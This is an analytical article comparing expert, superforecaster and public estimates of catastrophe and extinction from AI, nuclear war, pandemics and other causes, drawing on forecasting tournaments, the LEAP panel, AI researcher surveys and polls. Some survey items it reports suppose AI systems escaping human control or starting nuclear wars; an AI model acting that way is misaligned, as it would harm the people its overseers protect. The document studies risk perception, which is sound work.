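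The arguments Williams collected suggest why engineered pathogens ranked so low. Many forecasters doubted that a government that already has bullets, poisons and nuclear bombs would want a weapon it could not aim. Others replied that technology might make such weapons cheap or even targetable, and that a group that wanted to kill everyone would not care about aim. These arguments came from discussions of smaller bioweapons attacks, because the teams did not discuss extinction from pathogens.

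### Do specialists put their own field first?

Specialists gave higher probabilities than superforecasters for every human-made risk. If a ranking uses AI experts' forecasts for AI and nuclear experts' forecasts for nuclear weapons, AI comes first for both outcomes by 2100, at 12% against 8% for catastrophe and 3% against 0.55% for extinction. Superforecasters had the opposite order for catastrophe by 2100. The specialists' forecasts keep the superforecasters' order for catastrophe by 2030, with nuclear weapons at 1% and AI at 0.35%. For extinction by 2030, both specialist figures are 0.02%.

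But in a table with rows from different authors, AI might come first because it is more dangerous, or because people who study AI are gloomier about their subject than people who study nuclear weapons. To tell these apart, one would want every group's median for every risk. The institute's posts on the three risks give part of that table for extinction by 2100, and dashes mark the combinations that they leave out:

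| Group | AI | Nuclear weapons | Pathogens, engineered and natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 3% | – | – |
| Nuclear experts | – | 0.55% | – |
| Biorisk experts | – | – | 1.01% |
| General existential risk experts | – | 0.7% | – |
| Experts in other fields | – | 0.19% | – |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.074% | 0.012% |

The table doesn't include nuclear experts' forecasts for AI or AI experts' forecasts for nuclear war, so it cannot show whether specialists put their own field first. It does let us compare how much nuclear experts and other experts worry about nuclear weapons. Nuclear experts gave a median of 8% for nuclear catastrophe by 2100, the same as experts in other fields, while the 15 general existential risk experts gave 7.24%. For extinction, nuclear experts gave 0.55%, about three times the figure from experts in other fields, and general experts gave 0.7%. The extinction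 figures come from 13 nuclear experts and 14 general experts, so the small difference between those two groups means little.

So specialization alone does not seem to make people rate a nuclear catastrophe as especially likely. Nuclear experts and superforecasters differed by a factor of two on catastrophe but by more than seven on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about whether a nuclear war would happen. Their shorter-run forecasts are consistent with this. Superforecasters gave a 4% chance that a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, and nuclear experts gave 4.5%, though only four nuclear experts answered.

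Williams states that every group of participants judged biological risks the least likely of the three human-made risks to cause extinction, even when specialists judged their own fields. That cannot be right for the specialists, because the biorisk experts' median was 1.01% and the nuclear experts' was 0.55%. But only seven biorisk experts answered the final survey, and one or two different replies could have changed their median a lot, so it is unclear whether biological or nuclear risk ranks second to AI in the specialists' forecasts.

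Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability, about 0.004%, for extinction by 2100 from asteroids, solar flares and similar causes, so the experts were not more pessimistic about every risk. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this was a favorite finding, because it shows that the two groups can agree on a very small probability when there is a historical base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. The two groups' large disagreements were about risks for which the past is a much weaker guide.

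Within each group, people who rated one risk as likely tended to rate the others as likely too. Karger suspects this reflects a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is, but admits it might just be optimism or pessimism. Either would affect the size of a person's estimates more than how they rank the risks.

The estimates for AI and nuclear weapons follow this pattern for extinction by 2100. AI experts' estimate of the risk from AI was 7.9 times the superforecasters', and nuclear experts' estimate of the risk from nuclear weapons was 7.4 times the superforecasters'. The risk from AI is therefore between 5 and 5.5 times the risk from nuclear weapons, whether one uses the specialists' estimates or the superforecasters'.

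### Dividing money and researchers

The organizers also asked participants, before and after the tournament, how they would divide resources among the risks. Hadshar reports three questions:

- how to divide an extra $10,000 for avoiding existential risk
- how to divide the time of 100 new researchers with general skills
- how to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spends anything on avoiding catastrophic risk

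Superforecasters and experts each answered all three questions in both surveys, giving twelve sets of answers. AI received the largest share in eleven. The exception came after the tournament, when superforecasters gave the largest share of the $50 billion to nuclear risk and the second largest to AI.

This doesn't amount to eleven more votes for AI as the most probable disaster, because someone who divides money well considers how much danger the next dollar would remove. That depends on how much other people already spend and whether spending helps at all. Suppose nuclear war has a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe and AI has a 2% chance. Many governments already work on nuclear war, so another million dollars would reduce its risk by a thousandth, or 0.004 percentage points. Few people work on AI, so the same million would reduce its risk by a hundredth, or 0.02 percentage points. The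 money would remove five times as much risk if spent on AI, even though a nuclear catastrophe is twice as likely.

Hadshar offers a similar explanation, that participants may see AI as underfunded now even if superforecasters think it should get less than nuclear risk overall. The $50 billion question removes existing spending from the comparison, and AI's share was smallest on that question across both groups and both surveys.

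The wording may also have contributed, because the $10,000 question refers to existential risk and the $50 billion question refers to catastrophic risk. Superforecasters put AI first for extinction and nuclear weapons first for catastrophe, so a participant who took each phrase literally might divide the two sums differently for that reason alone. Answers to the $50 billion question still do not rank the risks by probability, since a participant could give little to a likely disaster that no amount of money would prevent.

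### Whose figures deserve more trust

The groups still disagreed after months of debate. In their private forecasts at the start, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.5% and AI experts put it at 6%. At the end, the figures were 0.38% and 3%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger advised Rodriguez and Harris not to read much into this change, partly because many more experts than superforecasters dropped out.

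Some of the exchanges were poor. Karger recalled one in which an expert justified a forecast by citing Ord's book, and a superforecaster answered that this was only one philosopher's opinion and no evidence at all. The complaint is fair, because the expert's forecast is supposed to be an independent check on Ord. In other exchanges, people admitted that they had overlooked a fact and changed their numbers.

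If the groups do not agree, one option is to give more weight to people with high reciprocal scores, which lowers the estimated risk from AI considerably. The 16 superforecasters in the top fifth put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The five AI experts in the top fifth put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts. Hadshar reports that in both groups, people with higher scores gave lower estimates of catastrophe and extinction generally.

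The high-scoring superforecasters gave AI 0.088%, barely above the 0.074% that all superforecasters gave nuclear weapons. For 2050, the high scorers gave AI 0.002%, well below the 0.01% that all superforecasters gave nuclear weapons. The high scorers probably gave lower figures for nuclear weapons too, so the comparison does not show that they ranked nuclear war first. But if only the AI figures were too high, AI's lead over nuclear war among superforecasters would be fragile.

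There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these scores. Superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters form a small community whose members have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may just know how their peers think. The method also favors typical opinions, because most people assume to some extent that others think as they do, which leads to larger errors the more extreme their own views are.

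*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most convinced of the danger from AI overestimated how high other people's long-range AI forecasts would be. They also made unusually extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. The paper suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their beliefs, and do so more freely when no result could embarrass them for decades. This is a reason for some caution about the highest AI figures, but people who misjudge others' opinions about AI may still be right about AI, even if their own opinion is unusual.

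Actual events are a better test, but so far they can only test the short-run forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve, out of the tournament's 172. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a comparison sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted no change or a continuation of current trends.

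Both groups expected much slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to the outcomes on three standard tests for language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
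| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

This result partly favors the AI experts, and anyone who thinks that AI is dangerous mainly because it is improving quickly has reason to regard the superforecasters' low figures with some suspicion. But on the climate questions, the experts missed by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their greater accuracy on AI, where change was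 fast, may partly reflect a general expectation of rapid progress.

Accuracy on the short-run questions also does not show whose extinction forecasts to believe. The institute found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant, between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risk. The third of participants most worried about AI and the third least worried had very similar median short-run forecasts, which may be one reason the correlations were so weak.

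In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger therefore declined to choose between the groups and warned that the truth need not lie between the two groups' figures. Karger suggested trying both sets of numbers to see whether the decision changes. Whether AI ranks above nuclear war as a risk by 2100 depends on which group's numbers are used for catastrophe, but not for extinction.

The age of the forecasts also affects the catastrophe result most. If superforecasters raised their AI figure by a factor of only 1.9, it would overtake their figure for nuclear weapons. They gave the AI figure before ChatGPT existed, and they underestimated AI progress on all four measures that have resolved. However, faster progress on tests need not mean a proportionate increase in danger. The superforecasters were also weighing the war in Ukraine in the autumn of 2022. Some argued that the war made the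 period unusually dangerous, while others thought their colleagues were giving too much weight to recent news.

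## Panels and surveys of AI experts and other specialists

The tournament's forecasts are now four years old. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group that forecasts AI's progress and effects. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. The ninth survey, Wave 9, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and is the most recent large study to compare the risk from AI with the risk from all causes combined.

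Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports that almost 350 experts took part in the first three LEAP surveys, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 especially engaged members of the public. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that, of the 277 experts who answered that round, 97 worked at policy think tanks, 63 were computer scientists, 60 were economists and 57 worked in industry. No category covers nuclear weapons or disease. The experts who estimate the risk from AI therefore follow the subject closely, but their estimates for all causes also depend on what they happen to know about other dangers.

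### AI's share of the total risk

The institute kept the tournament's threshold for a global catastrophe, the death of more than 10% of humanity. It asked the panel to suppose first that AI progress up to 2030 would be slow, then that it would be rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The examples of rapid progress in *Introducing LEAP* include AI that writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, develops new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks.

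The table shows the experts' median probabilities of a global catastrophe caused by AI. The figures for the two scenarios come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and the figures without a scenario come from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
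| No scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

For a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, the experts gave a median of 15% under rapid progress and 10% with no scenario attached.

The institute also divided each respondent's figure for AI by the same person's figure for any cause. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk to AI under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. These shares are more informative than a ratio of two medians because each is calculated from one person's answers. In the rapid scenario, at least half of the experts attributed two thirds or more of the risk to AI, so they must rank it first, since all other sources together make up at most a third.

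That reasoning assumes that the sources do not overlap, and some panelists doubted that they can be separated. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every path to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Suppose the total risk is 15% and AI accounts for 10 points, including 6 from nuclear wars that AI systems start. If nuclear wars without AI add another 4.5 points, a table that counts every nuclear war in the nuclear row would show 10.5% for nuclear war and 10% for AI. Panelists who gave AI a low share disagreed that it is part of everything and treated the other dangers as large risks in their own right.

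Under slow progress, AI's rank cannot be determined, because the institute did not ask about the other sources separately. Together they account for about 70% of the risk, so AI would rank first only if nuclear war, pandemics and every other source each accounted for less than about 30%.

The tournament results give some idea of how the 70% might divide. In the superforecasters' medians for catastrophe by 2100, nuclear weapons made up about 58% of the non-AI risk. If the same proportion held in LEAP's slow scenario, nuclear weapons would account for about 40% of the total and AI for 30%. On that assumption, AI would rank first once its share passed about 37%. The LEAP experts' medians for AI and for any cause, given without a scenario, imply that AI's share is about half, which would put it well ahead. These are rough estimates because the 58% figure comes from different people four years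 earlier.

*Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance, which leaves about half for something in between. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the eighth survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required a system that outperforms very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050.

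The experts may be underestimating AI progress again. In the same survey, their median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. When the survey opened in April, the best model had reached 1.5 hours. By 8 May, before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours. If the rapid scenario is likelier than the panel thought, AI's lead over the other sources of risk is probably larger too.

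The panel considers smaller AI disasters much more likely than ones that kill hundreds of millions of people. The median probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about this kind of event, unlike in the tournament, so people can be skeptical of the worst outcomes and still think serious harm is likely.

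### Two panels, two orders

LEAP and the tournament share a threshold and two dates, so LEAP's figures for AI can be compared with the tournament's for nuclear war. The tournament's nuclear experts gave a nuclear catastrophe a 3.4% chance by 2050 and an 8% chance by 2100. LEAP's experts gave an AI catastrophe 2% and 5%. In this comparison nuclear war ranks above AI at both dates, whereas the forecasts of the tournament's own AI experts had put AI ahead.

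The makeup of the panels is a more likely reason for the lower AI estimates than the pace of AI progress. LEAP has many economists and policy researchers, while the tournament's experts were people willing to spend four months on existential risk. AI progress was faster than the tournament's participants expected, so it can hardly explain the lower estimates.

LEAP's experts probably do not rank nuclear war first. Their medians of 10% for any cause and 5% for AI leave roughly 5 points for everything else, less than the 8% that the nuclear experts gave to nuclear war alone. Taking each estimate from specialists in that risk, with LEAP's experts for AI, therefore puts nuclear war first, while using LEAP's experts for both puts AI first or close to it. Nuclear specialists know more about nuclear war, but using one group has the advantage of applying the same general optimism or pessimism to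 both risks.

The institute has also begun to put these questions to AI models. In September 2026 it took the median forecast of four of them, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1:

| Date | Catastrophe from AI | Catastrophe from any cause | AI as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | 0.04% | 25% |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 1.1% | 43% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 8.5% | 71% |
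| By 2100 | 12.3% | 19% | 65% |

The last column divides one median by another. As in the tournament, AI matters more at the later dates. For 2100, the models' probabilities are about double those of the LEAP experts. The individual forecasts for AI by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute takes the models seriously because one of them matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark that July. But language models learn from text that very likely includes Ord's table and the reports on the tournament, so their forecasts are weak independent evidence about the order of the risks.

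### Surveys that ask only about AI

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed machine learning researchers several times. It sent the 2023 survey to people who had published in any of six leading venues during the previous year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 of them. Most respondents received one of three questions about human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts had also asked two of these questions in 2022.

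| Cause named in the question | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 | Mean in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 10% | 10% | 19.4% |

The answers barely changed between the rounds, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in the meantime and the number of respondents roughly quadrupled. The aggregate forecast of when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people moved from 2060 to 2047, but the researchers evidently did not treat an earlier arrival as a reason to expect a worse result.

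The medians are inconsistent, however. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could end or disempower humanity, so it cannot be more likely than all of those ways together, but its median was twice as high as theirs in both years. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the group does not have a firm estimate if its answer doubles when the question names a mechanism.

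Respondents also estimated how good or bad the long-run effects of such machines would be. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was again 5%, but the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

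These answers cannot show where AI ranks, because the researchers gave no figure for any other source of risk. Comparing their 5% with a nuclear estimate from elsewhere gives a result that depends on the estimate chosen. The 5% is 50 times Ord's 0.1% for nuclear war and about nine times the 0.55% that the tournament's nuclear experts gave for extinction by 2100, but it is lower than the 8% the same experts gave for a nuclear catastrophe. Even a nuclear estimate for the same outcome and date would not settle the ranking if it came from other people, because a machine learning researcher who gives 5% for AI might give 1% or 10% for nuclear war.

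AI Impacts did compare dangers within AI, asking respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Some 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, and 73% did so for AI that lets dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Grace and colleagues point out that respondents may be concerned about a scenario because it would be disastrous or because it is likely, and the answers don't distinguish between these reasons.

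In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. These figures are far higher than the LEAP experts' 0.3% by 2030, but according to *New paper*, a post announcing the results, just over a million deaths could count as a catastrophic outcome. If AI were compared with pandemics and war at that threshold, it could easily rank well down the list, as it did in the 2008 conference survey.

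*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, and 38% preferred faster progress. The two surveys may differ too much in wording and respondents to show a trend. Someone who considers nuclear war the greater danger can also want AI to slow down, for instance because researchers and companies have more control over the speed of AI than over nuclear war.

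### What nuclear specialists expect

Estimates of nuclear risk show a similar gap. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the largest systematic survey of nuclear specialists, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran with the Open Nuclear Network. Participants estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, a century after Hiroshima. The median was 5% among 110 experts, 1% among 41 superforecasters and 10% in a sample of the US public.

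The experts had worked on nuclear policy or related subjects for at least five years, or for two years if they also had a relevant graduate degree. A quarter were born in the United States and 15% in Pakistan, and few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. The experts spread the risk of a nuclear catastrophe fairly evenly over five rivalries, assigning slightly more to Russia and NATO than to the others. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25% and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe.

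The experts' 5% for nuclear war and the 2% that LEAP's experts gave for an AI catastrophe by 2050 don't show which risk ranks higher, because the thresholds differ. The nuclear threshold is 10 million deaths, about an eightieth of LEAP's. A war between India and Pakistan could kill that many people without coming near LEAP's threshold. The nuclear study also has no question about extinction, the outcome for which AI usually ranks first.

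Thresholds do not explain all the differences between studies, either. Williams and colleagues convert the tournament's nuclear forecasts into yearly rates, and the superforecasters' 1.83% by 2050 becomes 0.063% a year. The later group's 1% by 2045 is about 0.05% a year. This later rate should be higher, probably much higher, because it covers wars that kill at least 10 million people, while the tournament's covers only those that kill at least 800 million. Different superforecasters answered at different times and some opinions may have changed, but discrepancies like this make small differences between studies hard to take seriously.

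Earlier surveys offer a limited check on nuclear specialists' forecasts. A 2005 survey of 79 experts on national security and the spread of nuclear weapons found a median estimate of a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. None occurred, but that estimate also implied an 80% chance of no attack. Eleven nuclear experts surveyed in 1997 put the chance of nuclear use in combat by 2047 at 29%, and 23 non-experts put it at 30%. So nuclear specialists do not always give higher figures than other people, although in 2024 their median was five times the superforecasters'.

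This study covers AI only as a part of nuclear risk. One of the six general policies that participants assessed would have the five permanent members of the UN Security Council stop using high-risk AI models in nuclear command systems. The institute also runs LEAP and could ask both groups about both risks. The answers would show whether nuclear specialists think nuclear war is more dangerous than AI, which can't be determined from their 5% estimate alone.

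### Leaders who rank 33 risks

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) does compare AI with many other dangers. The Forum surveyed over 1,300 people between 12 August and 22 September 2025. Business supplied 38% of them and academia 24%, and the rest came mainly from civil society, governments and international organizations. They rated the likely impact of 33 risks on a scale from 1 to 7, over two years and over ten. These are the places of AI, the risks that ranked first and some others that resemble rows in Ord's table:

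| Risk | Over two years | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather events | 4th | 1st |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30th | 5th |
| State-based armed conflict | 5th | 12th |
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1st | 19th |
| Biological, chemical or nuclear weapons or hazards | 28th | 20th |
| Infectious diseases | 27th | 22nd |
| Natural disasters unrelated to weather | 32nd | 33rd |

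Geoeconomic confrontation is the use of sanctions, trade restrictions and similar measures as weapons. AI climbed further than any other risk between the two horizons. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents see AI's dangers as still fairly distant, or as part of more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. If the second explanation is right, AI ranks lower because some of its harms are counted under other risks. Misinformation ranks fourth and cyber insecurity eighth at the ten-year horizon, and AI could worsen both.

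The ten-year list conflicts less with the existential risk tables than its top entries suggest. AI ranks fifth, well above nuclear and biological weapons and infectious disease, and seven places above armed conflict. The four risks ahead of it are extreme weather, biodiversity loss, critical change to Earth systems and misinformation, which don't usually rank near the top in lists of threats to human survival.

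Yet a rating of severity over ten years can have little to do with extinction. The Forum defines a global risk as one that would harm a significant proportion of the world's economy, population or natural resources, and its chapter on AI covers labor markets, societies and security. One respondent might rate AI highly because of lost jobs, while another might give nuclear weapons a low score because their use seems unlikely, even though it would be worse than anything else on the list. A scale from 1 to 7 also hides the size of the gaps between risks, which for existential risks can be a factor of a hundred or more.

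Among the large surveys of people here, only LEAP and the World Economic Forum's can support a ranking that includes AI and other sources of risk, and they rank different things:

| Survey or forecast | What respondents judged | Basis for ranking AI against other sources? | What comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts, rapid progress | Death of more than 10% of people by 2100, from AI and from any cause | Yes, if the sources do not overlap | AI, with 67% of the risk |
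| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts, slow progress | The same | No, since AI has only about 30% | Undetermined |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts, no scenario | The same | Partly, since AI has about half | Probably AI |
| Forecasting Research Institute, four AI models | The same | Yes, for 2050 and 2100 | AI |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI | No | No comparison |
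| MIT | Harm from 24 kinds of AI risk | No | No comparison |
| Williams and colleagues | More than 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons by 2045 | No | No comparison |
| World Economic Forum | Severity of 33 risks on a scale from 1 to 7 | Yes, for perceived severity | Geoeconomic confrontation over two years, extreme weather over ten |

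## What the public ranks first

In four polls from 2023 and 2024 that compared possible causes of human extinction, nuclear war usually ranked first. AI ranked anywhere from fifth to last, depending on what the pollsters asked people to do.

In April 2023, YouGov asked 1,000 US adult citizens to rate nine causes one at a time, for likelihood and then for concern. That year, the research organization Rethink Priorities asked Americans to choose the single most likely cause. *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (YouGov, 2023) describes a survey that YouGov has repeated in Britain since 2016, in which people could choose up to three causes from a list. In the summer of 2024, Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things most likely to cause extinction in the next hundred years, without giving them a list (*British public perception of existential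 risks*, 2024).

The table leaves out the single-choice poll. The percentages in the first two rows give the share of people who answered at least "somewhat likely" or "somewhat concerned".

| Task | Nuclear war or weapons | Climate change | Pandemics | AI | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate the likelihood of each cause (US, 2023) | 70% | 53% | 56% | 44% | 7th of 9 |
| Rate concern about each cause (US, 2023) | 66% | 52% | 53% | 46% | 5th of 9 |
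| Choose up to three from a list (Britain, 2023) | 55% | 38% | 29% | 17% | Joint 5th |
| Name three without a list (Britain, 2024) | 42% | 58% | 37% | 9% | 7th at best |

AI ranks two places higher for concern than for likelihood because two other causes fall below it, while its own percentage hardly changes. 98 Rock's *1000 people were asked what will end humanity. Heres the breakdown* (2023), a radio station's post, lists all nine likelihood figures, including 62% for an act of God and 50% for an asteroid. Only 42% of people were concerned about an act of God, and 37% about an asteroid. Someone who expects God to end the world may not see that as something to worry about.

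Few people choose AI when they can pick only one cause. Rethink Priorities estimated that 42% of Americans would choose nuclear war, 8% a pandemic and 4% AI, which came last of the five named causes. But this format exaggerates small differences. If everyone in a sample gave nuclear war a 10% chance and AI a 9% chance, they would all choose nuclear war. So although about ten times as many Americans would choose nuclear war as AI, they may not consider it ten times as likely.

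AI's rank may also vary with age. In YouGov's American poll, 60% of adults under 30 were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. Concern about nuclear weapons did not differ by age. If it was about 66% in every age group, AI trailed nuclear weapons by about 6 points among adults under 30 and 36 points among those 65 and over. But the younger group was also more concerned about climate change, by a similar margin, so AI may not have ranked any higher among them.

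### What people name without a list

As in Ord's table, the order depends partly on how the compiler groups the risks. Climate change leads the unprompted answers only because nuclear weapons and other kinds of war have separate categories. When Elsey and Moss combined these, 75% of people mentioned war or weapons of mass destruction, while 65% mentioned climate change or other environmental damage. So at least 33% mentioned war without mentioning nuclear or similar weapons. Cosmic events such as asteroids reached 25% and natural disasters 10%, which leaves AI seventh at best.

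Offering a list seems to raise the share of people who name AI in particular. Only 9% of Britons named it unprompted, but 17% chose it from YouGov's list, while climate change fell from 58% unprompted to 38% with a list. Elsey and Moss point out that nearly all their respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have chosen about two on average. That would lower every figure in the YouGov poll, yet AI's was still higher there. They suggest that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry that it would look silly to write down. An earlier study by the Existential Risk Observatory, which also used unprompted answers, similarly found that about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI.

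Some of the public's order is hard to defend as a ranking by probability. *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought* (2023), from the careers organization 80,000 Hours, argues that climate change is unlikely to cause extinction and that an asteroid is even less likely to. 80,000 Hours has long treated AI as a top priority, so it is hardly neutral, but its claim about asteroids is well supported. The chance of a large impact this century is 1 in 120,000, so asteroids would belong above AI only if the chance of extinction from AI were below 0.001%, far lower than even the tournament's superforecasters thought.

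Large impacts become likely over millions of years, but the lack of a time limit cannot explain this ranking. Elsey and Moss asked about the next hundred years, and people still named cosmic events almost three times as often as AI.

### Percentages, and a paper that puts AI first

Asking members of the public for a probability for each cause would allow a direct ranking, but their answers vary a great deal. Elsey and Moss report that in an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%, while the most common answer was about 1%. The tournament's organizers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median for the same outcome and date was 2%. Education might explain part of the sevenfold gap between the medians, but a gap that large is a reason not to rely on either number. When the organizers later asked members of the public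 to answer in the form "1 in X", the estimates were far lower.

The 2% comes from *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023). Mandel, a psychologist at Canada's defense research agency, concludes that both experts and the public see a greater risk of catastrophe or extinction from artificial general intelligence than from any other source. This conflicts with every poll in the table.

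Mandel did not run a new poll. The paper's main comparison uses questions on Metaculus, where users estimated how likely each source was to be the cause if a global catastrophe occurred. These were the figures on 20 July 2023:

| Cause, if a global catastrophe occurs | Probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 41% | 291 |
| Nuclear war | 33% | 207 |
| Biotechnology | 27% | 196 |
| Climate change or geoengineering | 5% | 228 |
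| Nanotechnology | 3% | 160 |

Conditional probabilities like these rank the causes without showing how large each risk is. AI would account for 4.1 percentage points if the chance of a global catastrophe were 10%, but only 0.41 if it were 1%.

The figures also add up to 109%, before counting natural pandemics, asteroids or anything else. If each catastrophe has one cause, at least one figure must be too high. AI leads nuclear war by only 8 points, so if the 9-point excess were all in the AI figure, nuclear war would come first. Some overlap would be reasonable, since forecasters could count a nuclear war started by AI under both causes. The questions also attracted different numbers of people, who may not have shared the same general outlook.

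AI's lead on Metaculus was recent. From September 2019 to September 2022, the AI figure stayed between 20% and 30%, and afterwards it ranged from 30% to 50%. The nuclear figure changed much less, despite the war in Ukraine. Mandel links rising concern about AI to the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

Metaculus users are a poor stand-in for the public because they choose to forecast and can pick the questions that interest them. Mandel's other comparison uses the tournament's experts and superforecasters. The paper includes their medians for extinction, in which AI ranks first, but omits their medians for catastrophe, in which nuclear weapons rank ahead of AI among superforecasters.

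For the public, Mandel relies on the college graduates' estimate of 2%. AI experts gave 3%, so the two groups roughly agree about the size of the risk from AI. But Mandel does not give the graduates' figure for nuclear war, so their 2% cannot show that they ranked AI first. The paper is better evidence about people who forecast regularly. In a YouGov poll of the general public three months earlier, AI came seventh.

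### Has AI climbed since 2023?

The British list has the longest record. The share of people who chose AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in 2023. No other cause gained in the 15 months after February 2022. But the share who expected an extinction event in their lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%.

The share of people choosing pandemics changed much less after Covid. YouGov found that 27% of Britons chose them in 2016 and 30% in 2022, a difference within the margin of error. People who had just lived through a pandemic may have concluded that humanity can survive one, whereas AI in 2023 was new to most of them and constantly in the news.

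Two large surveys from 2026 compare AI with other dangers, and AI ranks much higher in both. The insurer AXA surveys the public and risk experts about emerging risks every year. In Ipsos' *AXA Future Risks Report 2026* (2026), AI rose from seventh to second among the public in a single year, behind climate change, and from fourth to first among the experts. The AI category includes big data, however, and the rest of the experts' top ten consists of risks such as cyberattacks, energy, social tensions and financial stability. As with the World Economic Forum's ranking, a high place on that list doesn't necessarily mean that people expect AI to kill anyone.

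The other survey is Chapman University's annual study of American fears, which ranks them by the share of people who are afraid or very afraid. In the spring of 2026, AI entered the top ten for the first time. Corrupt government officials came first, as they do every year. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process came third, just behind another world war, and AI hurting the economy seventh. Both AI fears ranked above climate change, which AXA's respondents put ahead of AI.

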